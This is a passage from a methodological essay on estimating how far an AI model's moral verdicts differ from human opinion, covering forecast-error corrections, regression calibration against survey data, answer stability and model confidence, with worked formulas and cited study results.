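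In many fields, repeating a measurement exposes this kind of mistake, because the second measurement contains new noise. Asking the model again doesn't help much, since it will usually make the same forecast with the same error. It is more useful to survey people on the selected questions and report v − t. The selection doesn't bias that figure, because the gap contains no survey data. Selecting the questions with the largest *measured* true differences would introduce a new bias, because it would favour questions on which the survey happened to be wrong. A second sample of people would correct for that.

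The formula needs adjusting if the averages are not zero. Suppose forecasts of approval are 8 points too low on average and verdicts don't lean either way on average. The average gap is then +8 points. A 30-point gap is 22 points above that average, so the expected true difference is 0.31 × 22, or about 7 points.

The formula also suits graded ratings better than firm yes-or-no verdicts, whose true differences don't follow a bell curve.

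### When the two errors move together

True differences and forecast errors may also be correlated. If a model projects its own view onto other people, or misreads a scenario in the same way in both prompts, its forecast will err towards its verdict and the correlation will be positive. If it treats its own view as unusual and exaggerates how much others disagree, the correlation will be negative. With a correlation of r, and standard deviations of D for true differences and E for forecast errors, the formula becomes

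expected true difference = gap × (D² − rDE) ÷ (D² + E² − 2rDE).

The table applies it to a 30-point gap.

| Correlation r | D = 10, E = 15 | D = 15, E = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| +0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| +0.8 | −7 | 37 |

A positive correlation lowers the expected true difference when forecast errors vary more than true differences, and raises it when they vary less. In the right-hand column, forecasts move partway toward the verdicts, as in the false consensus effect, so the gap shows only part of the true difference. At a correlation of 0.8, the expected true difference there is larger than the gap.

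The −7 in the other column is more surprising. When D is 10, E is 15 and r is 0.8, each point of true difference comes with an average of 1.2 points of forecast error. If a verdict is 10 points above human opinion, the forecast tends to be 12 points above human opinion, so the gap tends to be −2. A large positive gap is therefore more likely to come from a verdict below human opinion than from one above it.

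Finding D, E or r requires surveying people on at least some of the questions, and the calculation must allow for the survey's sampling error. If the survey underestimates approval on a question, both the measured true difference and the measured forecast error will be too high. Sampling error therefore adds its variance to D², to E² and to rDE, the covariance between the true difference and the forecast error. The split-sample estimate gives the amount to subtract from each.

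### Correcting forecasts with known answers

Survey results for some questions can also correct the forecasts for others. The simplest method is to subtract the average forecast error, but this doesn't help if the forecasts are too flat or too extreme. Fitting a straight line between forecasts and survey results can correct both the average error and the spread.

Suppose a model forecasts 30%, 50% and 70% approval on three surveyed questions, and the survey results are 20%, 50% and 80%. The model has understated every majority, and the line that fits is

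corrected forecast = 1.5 × forecast − 25.

Applying it to three questions that have no survey gives new gaps.

| Verdict v | Forecast | Gap | Corrected forecast | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | +30 | 65 | +25 |
| 80 | 65 | +15 | 72.5 | +7.5 |
| 30 | 35 | −5 | 27.5 | +2.5 |

The correction halves the second gap and reverses the sign of the third. A real application would need more than three surveyed questions and should test the line on surveyed questions not used to fit it.

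Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this idea on whole distributions. They used 92 questions from surveys about science and health, American public opinion, and values around the world. For each survey, model and forecasting method, they fitted a separate regression to predict the share of people who chose each answer option, given the model's forecast of that share. They rescaled the predictions to add up to 100% and tested each regression on questions that had not been used to fit it.

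The correction brought forecasts closer to people's answers in 94.8% of these combinations, by an average of 16.3%. In the others, where forecasts had usually been good already, it made them 4.1% worse on average. The correction often needed only one to ten examples, each consisting of one group's full set of answers to one question.

The correction helped the worst-performing methods most. When no group was named, it raised the five main models' average score for direct estimates from 80.1 to 85.1, where 100 is a perfect match. The score for repeated sampling with five answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6. The choice of method mattered much less after correction, which should make gaps computed with different methods more alike.

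However, some of this improvement may not reflect better knowledge of opinion. On the values survey, Kambhatla and colleagues asked 15 models for single answers to five paraphrases of each question, without naming a group. Ten of these models scored from 42.9 to 80.3 before correction, yet all ten scored exactly 80.3 afterward. Most likely, the regressions gave almost the same distribution whatever the model forecast. Such a correction can score well, as a uniform forecast does when people are divided, but it is useless for measuring gaps, because if every corrected forecast is the same, differences between the corrected gaps reflect only differences between the verdicts.

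A correction fitted to many groups at once can also make a good forecast for one of them worse. The correction raised the average score for Western Africa from 80.6 to 89.4, but lowered the score for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. The score for Llama-3.2-90B's forecast for Australia and New Zealand fell from 94.7 to 83.5. A researcher interested in one population should check the correction on that population rather than rely on the average across groups.

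Known answers can also go in the prompt, much as the people described by Moore and Small learned how others had performed. Kambhatla and colleagues gave models five examples this way and compared the results with a regression fitted to the same five examples. The scores are averages for the direct estimates of five models.

| Survey and prompt | Uncorrected | Examples in the prompt | Regression |
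|---|---|---|---|
| Science and health, no group named | 82.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Science and health, group named | 84.0 | 79.1 | 87.4 |
| American opinion, no group named | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| American opinion, group named | 83.4 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| World values, no group named | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| World values, group named | 75.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 |

Adding examples to the prompt improved the forecasts whenever the prompt named no group, and on the American questions it improved them more than the regression did. When the prompt named a group, the examples made the forecasts worse on two of the three surveys. The regression improved the average in every row, so it is the safer choice.

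### When a correction is valid

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) set out when researchers may rely on model answers in studies of human behaviour. In many studies, researchers show that a model matches people on one test, then use its answers in place of people's on a related one. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, but argue that it cannot support a firm conclusion unless two conditions hold.

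The model must not have seen the test questions in training, since its accuracy on those would overstate its accuracy on new ones. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot check this. The model's errors must also be unrelated to the variables being compared, or they will distort the quantity under study. For example, if a model overestimates one group's approval by 5 points and underestimates another's by 5, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is wrong by 10 points.

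High accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The same problem can affect a study that compares verdict gaps across topics, such as family and money. If forecasts are worse on one topic, the study will find a difference even if the model's verdicts are equally distinctive on both.

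Combining model answers with a human sample requires weaker assumptions. For an average over many questions, one such estimate is

corrected average = average human answer on the surveyed questions − λ × (average forecast on the surveyed questions − average forecast on all questions).

The weight λ determines how much the forecasts influence the estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and when λ is 1, it equals the average forecast on all questions minus the average forecast error on the surveyed ones. Researchers can choose the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate.

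With λ at 1, this method applies directly to the gap, because the average true difference equals the average gap plus the average forecast error. Suppose the average gap over 500 questions is +12 points, and a survey on a random 50 of them gives an average forecast error of −7 points. The average true difference is then about 5 points. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of this estimate is about 15/√50, or 2 points. The method doesn't assume that the forecasts are accurate. But it corrects only the average, so it doesn't identify which of the 450 unsurveyed questions have distinctive verdicts.

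According to Hullman and colleagues, such a correction requires that the surveyed cases come from the same distribution as the rest, or that the researcher know how to reweight them. They also say that the model must not have been trained on the data, and that the human sample must be large enough to estimate the model's errors reliably. A survey of the 50 easiest or most famous questions would fail the first requirement.

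The gains have been modest so far. In one application to moral dilemmas, combining 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 model predictions gave a result about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given, an improvement of 13%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the model's errors might do just as well with the human data alone. In a study of verdict gaps, they often would. Once people have answered a question, v − t measures the true difference without any forecast, so corrected forecasts are useful mainly when there are far more questions than a survey can cover.

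### Stable answers can be wrong

Researchers without survey data might look for signs of a good forecast in the model's own behaviour, such as whether the forecast stays the same when they repeat the test. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a discussion paper by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that examined this with a survey on plant-based meat alternatives. The team ran the survey in three weekly waves, collecting three human samples and generating 21 artificial ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

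Samples of artificial respondents generated in a single batch scored 0.59 on how consistently they reproduced their own results from wave to wave. A method that first created a varied set of characters and then expanded it into a larger sample scored 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions, and the methods that improved consistency did much less to improve agreement.

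A forecast's error can be split into a part that is the same every time and a part that varies at random. Averaging k repetitions divides the variance of the random part by k but doesn't change the constant part. A forecast that is always 20 points too low is stable, and so is the false gap it creates between the verdict and the forecast. Instability is more useful as a warning. If a forecast moves from 40% to 70% when the order of the options changes, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by 15 points or more.

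### Confidence is an unreliable guide

The model's confidence might also help identify bad forecasts. Dillion and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate each moral scenario and then state their confidence in that rating from 1 to 7. The table shows how confidence correlated with two kinds of error. If confidence were a useful sign, the correlations would be strongly negative, meaning that errors were smaller when the model was more confident.

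| Model | Error in the model's own rating | Error in direct estimates, total variation | Error in direct estimates, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −.21 | +.28 | +.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +.20 | .00 | +.15 |
| GPT-5 | −.02 | −.39 | −.33 |

The "error" in a model's own rating is how far that rating truly is from people's ratings. GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to this distance, so its confident verdicts were no more or less likely to differ from human opinion than its less confident ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were slightly farther from people's when it was more confident.

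GPT-5's forecasts tended to have smaller errors when it was more confident, with correlations of −.33 to −.40 between confidence and error on three distance measures. Confidence therefore helps somewhat in spotting bad forecasts, but even a correlation of −.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in error. GPT-5 was also reporting its confidence in its rating, not in its forecast. It was less confident on scenarios that divided people (a correlation of −.44 with the standard deviation of their answers), so its low confidence may mainly reflect disagreement among people, which also tends to make forecasts worse.

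The relationship between confidence and forecast accuracy is too unreliable to use without checking. GPT-3.5's forecasts were worse when it was more confident. In the same study's test of family values, the models did state their confidence in the forecast itself. Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts of country averages were somewhat better when it was more confident (−.22), but GPT-4.1's confidence was almost unrelated to its error (−.04). For averages across all 32 countries, GPT-4.1's forecasts were worse when it was more confident (+.35).

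Confidence could still help researchers correct for forecast error. If survey data show that a model's low-confidence forecasts miss by 20 points and its high-confidence ones by 10, a researcher can discount the gaps between its verdicts and forecasts more heavily when its confidence is low. Measuring those errors requires human answers, so confidence cannot replace them.

### Dilemmas that nobody has surveyed

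All these methods are weakest for new dilemmas, where a model's independent verdict might be most interesting. A new dilemma has no human benchmark until someone surveys people about it, and a correction learned on familiar questions may not work for it.

The evidence from surveys is fairly encouraging. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted corrections on two of their three surveys and applied them to the third. The resulting forecasts were less accurate than those corrected with data from the same survey, but they beat the uncorrected ones in 85.5% to 92.8% of cases. However, a correction could do this on almost any survey by spreading out overly concentrated forecasts, so the result doesn't show that it would forecast opinion accurately on an unusual moral question. The survey questions are also standard ones about public matters, and many of them have been in print for years.

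Testing on familiar questions can also make forecasts look too reliable, because the model may have seen those questions, or people's answers to them, in training. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points on familiar questions and 15 on new ones, and true differences have a standard deviation of 10 on both. A researcher who relied on the familiar questions would estimate a true difference of 15 points from a 30-point gap on a new dilemma, but the correct estimate is about 9.

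Few studies have tested models on new material. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested models and human forecasters on the same novel scenarios. They also cite evidence that success depends on the topic. Across a large set of published experiments, models reproduced 77% of the main effects overall, but only 42% of those on socially sensitive subjects such as race and gender.

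One remedy is to define a family of dilemmas in advance. A researcher could vary how many people are at risk, how the agent is related to them, what promise the agent has made and how severe the harm is. Four features with five versions each give 625 dilemmas. The researcher would then survey people on a random sample of them, fit the correction on half the sample and test it on the other half. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used this approach to estimate a model's accuracy over a family of economic games. Because the sample is random, the estimate is valid even if the model had memorised some of the games. Such an estimate applies only to the family sampled, so it wouldn't cover a dilemma with a feature that none of the surveyed ones had.

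Even a survey may not give a firm benchmark for a very strange dilemma. Hullman and colleagues note that the same person often answers the same question differently at different times, and this seems especially likely if people have never thought about the subject. Comparing two halves of the sample can't show how much the average would change after people had thought or talked about the dilemma, because both halves answered at the same stage. Asking the same people again some weeks later would show whether their opinion is settled enough to compare with a model's verdict.
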